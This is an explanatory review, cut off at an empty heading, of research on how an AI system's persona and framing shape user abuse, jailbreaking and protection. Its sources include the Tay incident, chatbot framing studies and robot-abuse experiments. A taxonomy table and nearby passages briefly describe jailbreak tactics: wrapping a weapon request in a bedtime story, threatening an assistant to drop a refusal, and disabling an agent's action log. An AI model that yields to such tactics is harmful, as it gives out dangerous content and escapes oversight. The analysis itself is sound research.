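# How an AI system's stated purpose and persona affect whether users attack or protect it

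## What it means to attack or protect an AI system

Companies give a chatbot, voice assistant or delivery robot a name and a manner, and tell people what it is for, such as companionship, tax advice or guarding a car park. Many users thank these systems or simply give them orders, some insult them, some try to get round their restrictions, and a few petition companies to keep an old model running. Psychologists, designers and security specialists have each studied part of this behaviour, mostly under different names. Their work bears on how much of the difference in treatment comes from a system's presentation, and whether a provider could make a system safer by presenting it well.

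It can be unclear which of two users of a companion chatbot is attacking it. One may call it stupid most evenings but never ask it for anything it would refuse. The other may be in love with it, believe that the company's restrictions stop it from speaking freely, and spend weekends writing prompts to remove them.

Official security glossaries in the United States differ on whether malice is part of the definition. The Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017) describes an attacker as someone acting "with malicious intent to compromise an information system", which excludes the devoted user, who means well. Yet the same glossary defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorized access or to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality, whatever the motive, so a person could apparently carry out an attack without being an attacker. The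 *attack* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes both kinds of wording. In *Explore Terms*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the extended definition of an attack requires only an intentional attempt to bypass security controls. If a chatbot's restrictions count as such controls, the devoted user is attacking it. The user who insults it is not attacking it under any of these definitions, because the insults don't change the system.

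In ordinary speech, people would classify the two users the opposite way, because they would look for ill will towards the character. The security definitions depend instead on what happens to the controls. An account of how presentation affects attacks has to consider both senses, so it needs terms to distinguish them.

### Purpose, persona and safeguards

A system's stated purpose is what the provider says it is for, in its name, description, marketing and opening message. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a similar term, "intended purpose", as the use the provider intends, as set out in instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Stated purpose is narrower because it covers only what reaches users, and few of them read technical documentation. The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed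 and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it in the course of its work. A bank that runs a chatbot bought from another company is a deployer. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. For example, a company that sells a chatbot as a romantic partner can foresee that some customers will ask for sexual content, even if its rules forbid it.

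The persona is the character the system presents, including its name, gender, age, manner and role. Two homework helpers with the same stated purpose could have different personas, such as a patient old schoolmaster and a cheeky classmate.

Framing means changing how a system is described without changing the system. Experimenters like it because if two randomly chosen groups use the same chatbot with different introductions, any difference in how they treat it, beyond chance, comes from the introduction. Comparing two personas is usually harder to interpret, because a new persona tends to change the system's replies as well, and users may be reacting to the replies.

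Safeguards are the training, filters, rules and monitoring that limit what a system will do. A threat model is an explicit account of what needs protection, who might attack it, how they might do so and what defences it has. NIST's definition of *threat modeling* also covers both attack and defence.

### Why presentation might matter

The best-known reason to expect an AI system's purpose and persona to affect whether users attack or protect it is the thesis that computers are social actors. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued from thirty-five studies that people apply to computers and television the rules they use with one another. Their standard example is politeness. People rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked the questions than when a different one did. Reeves and Nass held that such responses are automatic and occur in children and technology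 experts alike, even when people are convinced that the responses make no sense. They argued that people evolved to respond this way because, for almost all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person. They allowed that people can treat a machine as a mere tool, but thought this took effort and failed when people were tired or distracted.

The thesis does not require mind attribution, which means treating a machine as able to think, intend or feel. Reeves and Nass thought that people rarely mistook machines for humans and that such mistakes did not explain their results. Someone may type "please" to a chatbot out of habit, without thinking that it could mind if the word were missing.

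Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original politeness experiment, which had only ten people in each condition. A computer taught participants facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. They then rated it, either on the same machine or on an identical one next door. In the original study, the mean ratings were 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. Among Heyselaar's 132 participants, both means were 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. The paper also suggests that people may now assume all computers share data, and were therefore polite in both rooms. Both new means are close to the original same-machine mean, which fits this second explanation, though comparing samples three decades apart is a loose test. The result weakens the claim that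 people respond socially to any computer. It is less informative about systems with a persona, because the computer in this experiment had no face or voice and, unlike most chatbots, never called itself "I".

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to classify 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's assistant Claude. Users were blunt in 81.5% of the conversations, giving bare commands without softening or acknowledgement. They were neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. The share of hostile users may be a little low, because Anthropic first removed conversations that broke its usage policies (fewer than 5%), and the researchers had refined each classifier's instructions on just ten sample conversations. Even so, both hostility and courtesy were uncommon in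 these conversations.

People are curt with colleagues too, so bluntness alone does not refute Reeves and Nass. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) offer a fairer comparison in *Talking Past the Machine*. They cite earlier work in which politeness towards AI wore off faster than politeness between people. In their own analysis of 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between humans, hedging and softening went with closer matching of language between two people, but with looser matching when the AI produced them. The situations may explain part of this contrast, since the human pairs were peers who had been given material to discuss, while the ChatGPT users mostly wanted something done. Even so, the contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that people apply all their social rules to machines. Gambino, Fox and Ratan had already argued in *Building a Stronger CASA* that the thesis needs extending,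 because people, technologies and how they interact have all changed. It is safer to say that people bring some social habits to some machines, and that experiments are needed to find out which habits a given persona evokes.

A second theory makes more specific predictions. In their 2007 review *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick proposed that people judge one another mainly on warmth (having good intentions) and competence (being able to carry them out). People judge warmth first and give it more weight. Judgments of warmth predict whether people will actively help or attack someone, while judgments of competence predict whether they will passively associate with or neglect that person.

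Groups that survey respondents see as warm but incompetent, such as old people, receive both help and neglect. Groups they see as competent but cold receive cooperation while things go well and attack when social order breaks down; Fiske and her co-authors describe neighbours who shop at an outsider's store and later loot it. If the same pattern holds for AI, users would help a sweet, bumbling assistant and then ignore it, and they would rely on a cold expert system but sometimes attack it. One unkind act can ruin a person's reputation for warmth, while a reputation for competence survives a few blunders, so a provider that sells friendliness may have more to lose from a single bad incident. These claims are only hypotheses for AI because the research is on people, and much of the evidence on treatment consists of respondents' ratings of how society treats various groups.

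The two dimensions do at least describe how people see AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…". Answers included a friend, a library and a thief. The researchers scored the metaphors with language models and found that perceived warmth rose by 41% and perceived human-likeness by 34% over those months. Together with the type of metaphor, these perceptions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI and slightly less of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. The researchers measured attitudes and did not ask whether people who call AI a friend also refrain from abusing or jailbreaking it.

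### Four kinds of conduct and three objects

Hostile or self-serving conduct towards AI systems comes in four main kinds. Verbal abuse is insulting, threatening or sexually harassing the system. Jailbreaking is getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Exploitation is taking advantage of a system's cooperativeness for one's own gain, and it need not break a rule or express any dislike. Sabotage is blocking, damaging or disabling a deployed system.

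A user can attack or protect an AI system's character (the persona the user meets), its safeguards, or its deployment. The deployment is the running service or machine in its setting, together with the owner who pays for it and is responsible for it. The table gives an everyday example of each common combination of conduct and object.

| Conduct | The character | The safeguards | The deployment and its owner |
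|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal abuse | A customer calls a bank's chatbot a worthless idiot | A user threatens an assistant to make it drop a refusal | – |
| Jailbreaking | A teenager gets a toy shop's cheerful mascot to praise violence | A user hides a request for weapon instructions inside a bedtime story | A traveller talks an airline's chatbot into a refund that its rules forbid |
| Exploitation | A player takes the whole prize because the AI partner always shares | – | A driver cuts in front of a driverless car, knowing it will brake |
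| Sabotage | Pranksters teach a learning chatbot to repeat slurs | An employee switches off the log of an AI agent's actions | A resident puts a traffic cone on a driverless car's bonnet |

These categories overlap. A user who threatens an assistant to make it drop a refusal is both abusing it and trying to jailbreak it. Researchers who work with chat logs define the categories somewhat differently. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) distinguish insults and threats from coercion such as jailbreak prompts, and treat requests for harmful content as separate from both. They found that insult detectors and content filters flag largely different messages. Conversation logs also miss most sabotage and much exploitation, because acts such as cutting in front of a self-driving car involve no typed message.

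Protection comes in three forms. Restraint, the most common and the hardest to observe, is when a user could insult, trick or obstruct the system but does not. Intervention means acting against other people who attack the system, for example by telling a child to stop kicking a delivery robot or reporting a jailbreak to the company. Defence against the provider means resisting the company's own decisions, for example by campaigning to stop it from retiring or retraining a model. User goodwill is the general term for users' willingness to refrain from attacking a system, to report faults or to defend it.

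Defending an AI system against its provider is hard to classify, because the provider also installs the safeguards. The devoted user described at the beginning would probably call the weekend's work a rescue, but it appears in the table as jailbreaking, an attack on the safeguards. Both descriptions are accurate, since the same act protects the character and attacks the safeguards. The user who insults the chatbot every evening attacks only the character. A provider worried about dangerous outputs therefore has more to fear from the devoted user, at least if the jailbreak prompts work.

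A harder case is a curious user who asks once for something forbidden, such as how to make a nerve agent, gets a refusal and moves on. The user has no malice and doesn't try to bypass the safeguard, so the request belongs in no cell of the table, although a content filter might well flag it. If the user tries again, claiming to be a government chemist, the second request counts as attempted jailbreaking because it is a deliberate attempt to get past a control, even if idle curiosity is still the only motive. One such attempt is enough to count, but the risk it poses depends on what the system would have revealed and how many others are trying.

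### The argument that a likeable system is a safer one

Designers have an obvious reason to hope that presentation can do some of the work of security. If people are gentler with a machine they like, then a warm persona or a sympathetic purpose might reduce attacks at almost no cost. The hope runs together several claims that need separate evidence. Surveys of what people think of AI bear on perception and stop there. The average user's manners may reveal little about the small minority who would attack. Even a friendly system with few hostile users proves little by itself, because it may have attracted gentle people in the first place. Zeng and colleagues call hostility that users bring with them selection, and hostility that follows from what the system does elicitation; only elicitation is open to change by treating the same users differently. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

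1. The way a provider presents a system changes how users see it.
2. That change in perception changes what users do to the system.
3. The change in conduct extends to the people who would otherwise attack it.
4. Having fewer attackers makes the risk materially smaller.

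## How a description changes what users expect and what they do

Framing experiments can test the first two premises, but their weak point is usually what the researchers choose to measure. Much of the evidence comes from asking people how they feel about a chatbot, which is easy to do. Fewer researchers have recorded what people then did, and they have mostly found smaller differences.

### One travel bot, four descriptions

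Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, told participants they would chat with a travel-booking bot, but connected them to a person instead. The researchers had hired five customer-support workers, trained them to reply in an emotionally neutral way, and given them a database of flights and hotels. When a question went beyond the database, the workers replied that they didn't have that information, as a booking bot would. This setup, known as a Wizard-of-Oz design, gave every participant a competent partner regardless of what AI could do in 2020.

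Before the chat, participants in four groups read one sentence saying that the bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. A fifth group read no description. The workers did not know which description a participant had seen, so they could not adjust their behavior to it. Other people had already rated the toddler description as warm but incompetent, the teenager as neither warm nor competent, the executive as competent but cold, and the professional as both warm and competent.

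The 140 participants in this first study had to plan a holiday from Montreal, comparing New York, Berlin and Paris and choosing a hotel and two flights. Before they typed anything, they rated what they expected on a five-point scale. Expected warmth averaged 3.53 after a warm description and 2.71 after a cold one, and expected usability averaged 3.10 after a competent description and 2.41 after an incompetent one. The group without a description expected 3.35 for warmth and 2.99 for usability, close to the higher figures. Most of the difference came from unflattering descriptions lowering expectations, while flattering ones added little. This fits the finding of Cheng and colleagues that Americans' own metaphors for AI are generally warm and competent, so a provider that calls its bot friendly may be telling users what they would have assumed anyway.

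After the chat, participants rated how likely they would be to cooperate with the bot and to help it. The average was 4.23 among those who had read a warm description and 3.85 among those who had read a cold one. Competence had the opposite effect, with an average of 4.39 when the bot was described as incompetent and 3.69 when it was described as competent. Khadpe and colleagues explain the warmth result by assimilation, in which people seem to interpret the experience in line with what they expected. They explain the competence result by contrast, in which people seem to notice the gap between expectation and experience. For example, people are pleasantly surprised when a "toddler" books a flight and disappointed when a "trained professional" can't answer a question about luggage.

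The competence result may depend largely on the word "toddler". In a second study, Khadpe and colleagues compared five warm descriptions of increasing competence, with about twenty people reading each. Willingness to cooperate was 4.50 for the toddler and between 3.52 and 3.95 for the other four. The middle schooler, the second least competent of the five, scored lowest. If modest descriptions generally made people more willing to cooperate, it should have come second. The benefit also depends on surprise, and users who have since seen AI systems do a day's programming may no longer be surprised when one finds a hotel.

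In the third study, 80 new people judged the bot from its description alone. Their preference on competence was the opposite of that in the first study.

| Description | Willingness to cooperate after using the bot (out of 5) | Willingness to cooperate without using it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4.23 | 2.53 |
| Cold | 3.85 | 1.85 |
| Low competence | 4.39 | 1.58 |
| High competence | 3.69 | 2.80 |

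The columns are not strictly comparable, because the third study replaced a question about helping the bot with one about tolerating its errors, but the reversal is too large for the change in wording to explain. People who had only read the description favoured the trained professional, at 3.40, over the toddler, at 1.65. This partly supports the prediction, drawn from work by Fiske and her co-authors on how people treat one another, that a warm but incompetent assistant would receive both help and neglect. People who had not used the bot saw no reason to try it, while those who had used it showed it goodwill. A company can't easily attract users and keep them patient, since the description that makes people patient with a bot also discourages them from opening it. Warmth was an advantage in both columns.

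### What the travellers typed

Khadpe and colleagues also analyzed the chat logs and concluded that users' expectations changed but their behavior didn't. They used a standard program that sorts words into 82 categories, such as positive and negative emotion, and found no significant differences in how often each group of participants used each category. People who thought they were dealing with a cold executive used much the same kinds of words as those who thought it was a toddler.

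Participants who had read a warm description wrote 101 words on average, against 82 for those who had read a cold one, and stayed about four minutes longer. The researchers saw in the logs that the first group tended to ask more questions and to explore what the bot could do. The description alone changed how participants behaved, but it didn't obviously make them gentler, since a user trying one jailbreak prompt after another would also write more and stay longer.

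Participants in the study had little reason to be hostile. They were earning four dollars for a short booking task, the person on the other end was polite and capable, and nothing in the task rewarded trickery or insults. The researchers note that the structured task gave people little reason to stray from the subject, and that word categories can miss changes in language. So the logs can't rule out an effect of descriptions on abuse. The higher cooperation scores also don't prove that warm descriptions prevent abuse, because someone unwilling to help a bot may still have no inclination to insult it.

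By the end of the chat, people who had read a warm description and people who had read a cold one rated the bot as almost equally warm, at 3.64 and 3.50, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet they still differed in how willing they said they were to cooperate. This is puzzling if perception drives conduct, as the second premise assumes. First impressions may linger, or two survey questions about warmth may be too imprecise to detect a remaining difference in perception.

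### Tay and Xiaoice

Khadpe and colleagues then applied their idea to real products by asking fifty people to rate the descriptions of five social chatbots for warmth and competence. Two of the bots, Tay and Xiaoice, came from Microsoft. Tay, released in the United States, had a Twitter profile that introduced it as an "AI fam from the internet that's got zero chill!" Xiaoice, released in China, was described in phrases such as "sympathetic ear". The raters saw Tay as competent and very cold, and Xiaoice as warm. Xiaoice kept millions of users, while Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day because of what trolls had done to it.

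Microsoft unveiled its chatbot Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016, according to Fortune's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company meant Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. It had built filters and tested the bot on varied groups of users, and it expected Tay to improve by talking to more people. Instead, users got Tay to publish racist and sexist remarks. Some told it to repeat what they had typed, according to the technology news site Neowin. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that the account began by parroting users and ended by generating inflammatory material itself. Lee apologised on Friday 25 March.

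In the terms used here, this was sabotage of the character, which is very different from declining to help a travel bot. Tay also differed from Xiaoice in many ways besides its slogan.

The most obvious rival explanation is that the attack on Tay was organised. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". If that is right, what happened to Tay depended on a small group with a plan, and the average American's reaction to the words "zero chill" hardly mattered. Microsoft had an interest in blaming outsiders, but it also admitted a "critical oversight" in failing to prepare for this kind of attack.

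Tay also answered publicly on Twitter, which made pranks more tempting because anyone could see a large company's account repeat a slur and then share the post. Xiaoice's users had no such audience, and they mostly wanted something else. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that young Chinese people messaged Xiaoice on their phones, often after a heartbreak or a lost job, and often told it "I love you".

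Tay also had features that made it easy to misuse. Users needed no skill to make it say anything they liked, because it would repeat any sentence on command, and because it learned from conversation, the damage could build up. Tay's website advertised this learning. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the site's promise that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Tay's presentation may therefore have contributed to the attack for a reason unconnected with warmth, since pranksters could see from it that what they typed would have an effect.

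Finally, the two bots operated in different countries. Microsoft launched Tay partly to see whether Xiaoice's success would carry over to what it called a "radically different cultural environment". Chinese platforms operate under state censorship, which gives both users and companies reasons to keep offensive material from spreading. Comparing two bots can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of a slogan.

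Tay's presentation as a whole may not have been cold. The raters judged a single line of text. According to eWeek, Microsoft designed Tay to mimic a young, "good-natured" American woman, and someone who chatted with it on the first morning might have called it friendly. The word "chill" may have lowered the warmth score, so the score may not reveal much about the persona users met.

Mitsuku weakens the warmth explanation. Raters found this chatbot's description warm, yet up to 30% of the messages it received were antisocial. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that the description, which called Mitsuku the best conversational chatbot in the world, also promised exceptional competence, and that this made people less willing to cooperate. That is possible, but two dimensions can easily be made to fit five cases, and if users had been kind to Mitsuku, its warmth would have been the explanation.

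Khadpe and colleagues write that nobody can prove the descriptions caused these outcomes, and they warn readers not to hold metaphors solely responsible. Krishna's article for a wider audience, Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* (2021), repeats the comparison without the warning. It states that Tay had low warmth and attracted antisocial users, and calls the team's results consistent with how people treated these products. A designer who reads only the article could easily conclude that a kinder slogan would have protected Tay from those users.

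### Hitting a robot called Frank

An older experiment tested behavior that at least resembles an attack. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) showed 101 people a Hexbug Nano, a toy robot the size and shape of an insect. The experimenter then handed each participant a mallet, without prior warning, and told them to strike the robot. The researchers timed how long each person hesitated.

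Some participants had first read a short text about the robot. One version gave it a name and a personality: "Frank is really friendly but he gets distracted easily." Frank liked to play, and his favourite colour was red. Another version described an "object" that had been around the lab for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly since. It gave the robot no name or friendly traits. A third group read nothing. For half of each group, the robot scuttled about beforehand, and for the other half it lay still.

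People hesitated for an average of 5.44 seconds before hitting Frank, compared with 3.53 seconds before hitting a robot without a story. They hesitated for 6.06 seconds before hitting the nameless object with a history, but the difference between the two stories was not statistically significant. Knowing that the object had a past seems to have been enough to make people hesitate longer, even without a likeable persona.

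The evidence for these averages is modest. Both comparisons barely reached statistical significance on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and neither would have reached it on a two-sided test. The clearest effect was for robots that lay still, where a story raised hesitation from 2.58 to 6.45 seconds, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the robot moved, the figures were 4.44 and 5.05 seconds, a difference that could have been due to chance. Darling and colleagues suggest that some people dislike anything that scuttles like a cockroach, or that the toy's simple movements fell short of the character in the story. The second explanation is another case of contrast, and it would be a problem for anyone who wants to describe a working product as more than it is.

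A story also seems to have affected some people more than others. Among those who saw a motionless robot with a story, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about compassion for others tended to hesitate longer (a correlation of 0.37). Without a story, there was almost no such relationship (−0.12). This makes it more likely that people hesitated out of sympathy, and not just because they didn't want to break something expensive.

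However, the average hesitation times don't show how many people a story stopped from hitting a robot. The researchers counted any refusal as a hesitation one second longer than the longest they had recorded, so the averages mix people who paused with any who refused. The experimenter also told participants to strike the robot, and someone who waits two more seconds before obeying an unpleasant order is in a different position from a teenager who has decided to kick a delivery robot. The order may even have hidden part of the effect, if people who would never have hit Frank on their own did so because a scientist told them to.

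### A chatbot with good or bad motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and Maes told each participant either that a mental health chatbot cared about them, that it meant to manipulate them, or that it had no motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the 310 participants chatted with the bot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Roughly half talked to a bot running on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules.

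Afterwards, 88% of the people who had been told the bot was caring agreed that it was, but only 44% of those who had been told it was manipulative thought it was. The description also affected how people rated GPT-3, which gave passable replies. On a seven-point scale for trustworthiness, people gave it 5.13 if they had been told it was caring, 4.59 if they had been told it had no motives and 3.81 if they had been told it was manipulative. The description made almost no difference with ELIZA, which talked nonsense and got very low scores from all three groups, between 1.8 and 2.1.

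Pataranutaporn told MIT News that describing an AI agent to users "also changes their behavior", and that the bot responds to this change. He described a feedback loop to Scientific American in which both the user and the AI become more positive when the user thinks the AI is caring, and more negative when the user thinks it is manipulative.

The published data support a narrower claim. The researchers scored each message for positive or negative sentiment to measure how the mood of the conversations changed, but they grouped the results by the motive each participant reported perceiving, not by the description each had been given. This loses the advantage of random assignment. Participants reported the motive after the chat, so a bad conversation may have led them to call the bot manipulative, rather than the reverse.

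Even with that grouping, the loop was clear only among people who saw GPT-3 as manipulative. Their messages became more negative as the chat went on, and so did the bot's. Among those who saw it as caring, the bot's messages became slightly more positive on one of the two sentiment measures, but the users' messages showed no trend. The averages for the group that saw it as manipulative imply that it had only about sixteen members, and the analysis appears to count each message as a separate observation, which would make the negative result look more certain than it is. The length of conversations with GPT-3 did not differ across the groups that the researchers assigned at random.

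If the negative half of the loop is real, it matters more to a provider than the positive half, because distrust may spoil a conversation more easily than a promise of kindness improves it. This would fit the travel-bot study, in which cold descriptions lowered expectations more than warm ones raised them, and the finding that a person can lose a reputation for warmth through one unkind act.

### Newer experiments with language models

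More recent work has mostly found a wider gap between what people believe and what they do. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed three groups a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, while a fourth group saw no video. In the first study, with 470 people, those who watched the companion video attributed more thought and feeling to language models than the others did. A second study nine months later, with 604 new participants, found the same effect.

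The later group also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of an AI system called Theta. The researchers had written Theta's answers in advance and made half of them wrong. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video, differences no larger than chance would produce. The videos changed participants' idea of what a language model is but had no detectable effect on how often they followed its advice.

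The one exception was that people who had watched the machine video were especially wary of Theta's self-contradictory answers, agreeing with 57% of them, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. So a description can affect what people do when it draws attention to something relevant to the task. Chen and colleagues also found that briefly using Theta weakened the effect of the companion video. Viewers who answered the questions before giving their opinions credited language models with less reasoning and knowledge than viewers who gave their opinions first.

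In the first study, people who watched the companion video trusted the output of language models less than people who watched the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). A provider that wants users to report faults or follow safety advice might therefore prefer to present its system as reliable rather than as a friend.

Labels that identify a partner only as human or artificial can make even less difference. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports no detectable difference in how much people gave when they made repeated contributions to a group with one member labelled as either human or AI. They responded instead to how generous the group had been. The design may partly explain this, because participants saw only anonymous totals and could not tell what the labelled member had done. They also could not cheat the AI without cheating everyone else.

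Other descriptions don't even change what users expect, because people's prior opinion of AI is too strong. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) gave 66 people either a positive or a negative description of an AI system that did nothing. Both groups expected to perform better with its help.

Outside the laboratory, differences in how companies present their products go along with larger differences in how users respond. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of Replika, which its maker sells as a companion, with users of ChatGPT. Replika's users felt more love and respect for their chatbot, although the two groups were much alike in personality and mental health, which makes it less likely that Replika simply attracts unusual people. But users had chosen their chatbot and may have wanted different things from it, and the two products behave differently, so the comparison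 can't isolate the effect of the description. Love and respect are also, again, attitudes rather than behavior.

### How far the first two premises hold

The first premise, that presentation changes how users see a system, is well supported. A single sentence changed how users saw the travel bot, and the companion video had the same effect on two separate samples. The effect is smaller when users already expect what the provider tells them, and it can fade once they have used the system. A favorable description also does little for a poor system. A slogan will therefore probably affect users less than their first ten minutes with the system.

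The second premise has much less support. When researchers changed only the description, people wrote about twenty more words to a travel bot and waited two or three seconds longer before hitting a toy. They were no more likely to follow a chatbot's advice overall, and no less generous to a group that included a member labelled as an AI. Descriptions may still affect conduct, since several of these experiments were small and most of the tasks left little room for an effect to show. None of the experiments let people choose freely between insulting a system and leaving it alone, or gave them a reason to get around its safeguards. A provider that finds its users warmer towards a renamed chatbot has evidence about their attitudes, but would still need to count insults and jailbreak attempts before and after the change to learn whether their behaviour changed too.

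## Whether seeing a mind in a machine protects it

Several descriptions in those experiments, such as a chatbot that cares or a toy robot that likes to play, invited people to attribute a mind to the machine. Psychologists usually divide mind attribution into two parts, the capacity to act, which includes planning, remembering and choosing, and the capacity to feel, which includes pain, fear and pride. People can attribute one without the other. A chess program seems to plan, but hardly anyone believes it minds losing, while a newborn baby feels hunger but doesn't plan.

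The argument that seeing a mind in a machine protects it depends mainly on seeing it as able to feel. Seeing it as able to act may instead make it seem to deserve blame. If a robot can suffer, hurting it is wrong, and most people don't like to think of themselves as cruel. *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) cites research on aggression between people, in which attackers first come to see their victims as slightly less capable of thinking and feeling. That makes it easier for them to justify the attack to themselves.

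Keijsers and her co-authors also describe a rival argument, that bullies want to hurt or humiliate, so a robot that seems to notice an insult would be a more tempting target than one that doesn't. Both arguments could be right about different people. A lifelike robot might discourage most people from abusing it but tempt a few, in which case an experiment that reports only averages would show little change.

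It also matters whose reaction an experiment measures. An onlooker who disapproves when a stranger kicks a robot might still be rude to the same robot when alone with it. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) gives practical reasons why researchers often study onlookers: ethics boards may not approve experiments in which people abuse a robot, participants behave well when they know a scientist is interested, and sophisticated robots cost too much to break.

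### What onlookers condemn

Bartneck and Keijsers used videos that show the same abuse of a human and of a robot. The videos came from Corridor Digital, a studio that had made a spoof in which engineers torment Atlas, a humanoid robot from the company Boston Dynamics. The studio filmed an actor as the victim, then used the actor's movements to animate a computer-generated robot. The researchers obtained both versions and cut each into 14 clips of abuse, ranging from insults and kicks to a shooting, and two clips in which the victim fights back. Each participant saw either the human or the robot version. The main analysis covers 127 people and excludes another 39 who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic.

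Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". The abuse averaged 2.40 when the victim was a human and 2.53 when it was a robot, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that people thought mistreating a robot was as immoral as abusing a human.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Each participant saw only one victim, so nobody directly compared shooting a person with shooting a robot. The clips of someone firing a gun at a human colleague also received a strangely mild score, between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". Some viewers may have guessed that the actor was in no danger, even if they passed the realism check. When the analysis included the excluded participants, the gap grew to 2.41 against 2.61, just short of statistical significance.

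The clips of the victim fighting back produced a clearer difference. Participants rated the human's blows 3.74 for acceptability and the robot's identical blows 2.99, apparently because they saw the robot's as more abusive. They seem to have granted the robot some protection from harm but less of a right to defend itself. Bartneck and Keijsers compare this with earlier interviews by Kahn and colleagues about a robot that protested when an adult put it in a closet. Just over half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt the robot by locking it away or crushing it. Fewer than one in ten objected to owning or selling it, and the vast majority saw no need to pay it for a day's work. Such sympathy might discourage people from hitting a machine but not from exploiting it.

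In the first experiment in *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers and her co-authors varied whether a robot was described as having a mind. They asked 193 people online to read about someone mistreating the robot, for instance by insulting it or refusing to split a reward with it. One introduction described the robot as proud of its past demonstrations and able to get upset, while the other described it as only mimicking such responses. Condemnation of the mistreatment averaged 3.27 out of 7 when the robot was described as having a mind and 2.96 when it wasn't.

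The difference is reliable but small, and it could have several causes. The first introduction described the robot as able to think and feel, and also as having "his very own personality", so readers may simply have liked it more. There was also no neutral introduction for comparison, so denying the robot a mind may have lowered sympathy more than claiming one raised it, much as unflattering descriptions of the travel bot changed expectations more than flattering ones did. The effect of the robot's own protests was less certain. Condemnation was 2.86 when the robot stayed silent and 3.29 when it protested emotionally, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Condemnation after an unemotional protest fell between the two.

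A provider can also suggest a mind through a robot's appearance, but making a robot look more human might backfire. According to the uncanny valley hypothesis, people warm to robots that look more human, but a close, imperfect likeness repels them. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this discomfort also reduces sympathy for a robot under attack. They showed each of 201 people one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, and used webcams to detect angry facial expressions.

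| Robot | Abuse in the video | Perceived humanness | Self-reported anger | Self-reported guilt | Brief angry expressions per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | A person breaks its legs one by one | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged | People kick and push it over | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | People hit, shove and taunt it | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Viewers found the two-legged robot the creepiest, but it provoked about as much reported anger on its behalf as the humanoid did, and more angry faces. Yang and colleagues conclude that human-likeness increases the urge to protect a robot, whether or not it is unsettling.

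However, the videos differed in the kind of abuse as well as the robot. Kicking and shoving look like playground bullying, and one viewer of the two-legged robot imagined "a small child being bullied". Breaking the spider robot's legs may look more like a durability test, and some viewers took it that way. People might have been just as angry if someone had shoved and taunted the spider. It is also unclear how human the third robot looked, because the paper calls it humanoid when describing the methods and "animal-like, four-legged" when reporting viewers' comments. Viewers rated it about as human as the two-legged robot.

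Seeing a robot abused may lead onlookers to attribute a mind to it. Kuster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, found that visible harm made people credit the victim with more mind. Swiderska and Kuster, in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, describe a similar result from earlier work by Ward and colleagues on victims of intentional harm. Any sympathy that results from seeing the harm would come too late to prevent the first attack.

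Yang and colleagues recommend human-like features for robots that work where abuse is likely. These features would help only if potential abusers felt what the study's viewers felt or if bystanders stepped in, and the study measured neither. In 2017, police in Mountain View, California, arrested a drunk man who had knocked over a security robot in a car park. A local sympathised with the robot, calling the attack pathetic because the victim "doesn't even have any arms", but the man had attacked it anyway.

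### Shocks and hammers

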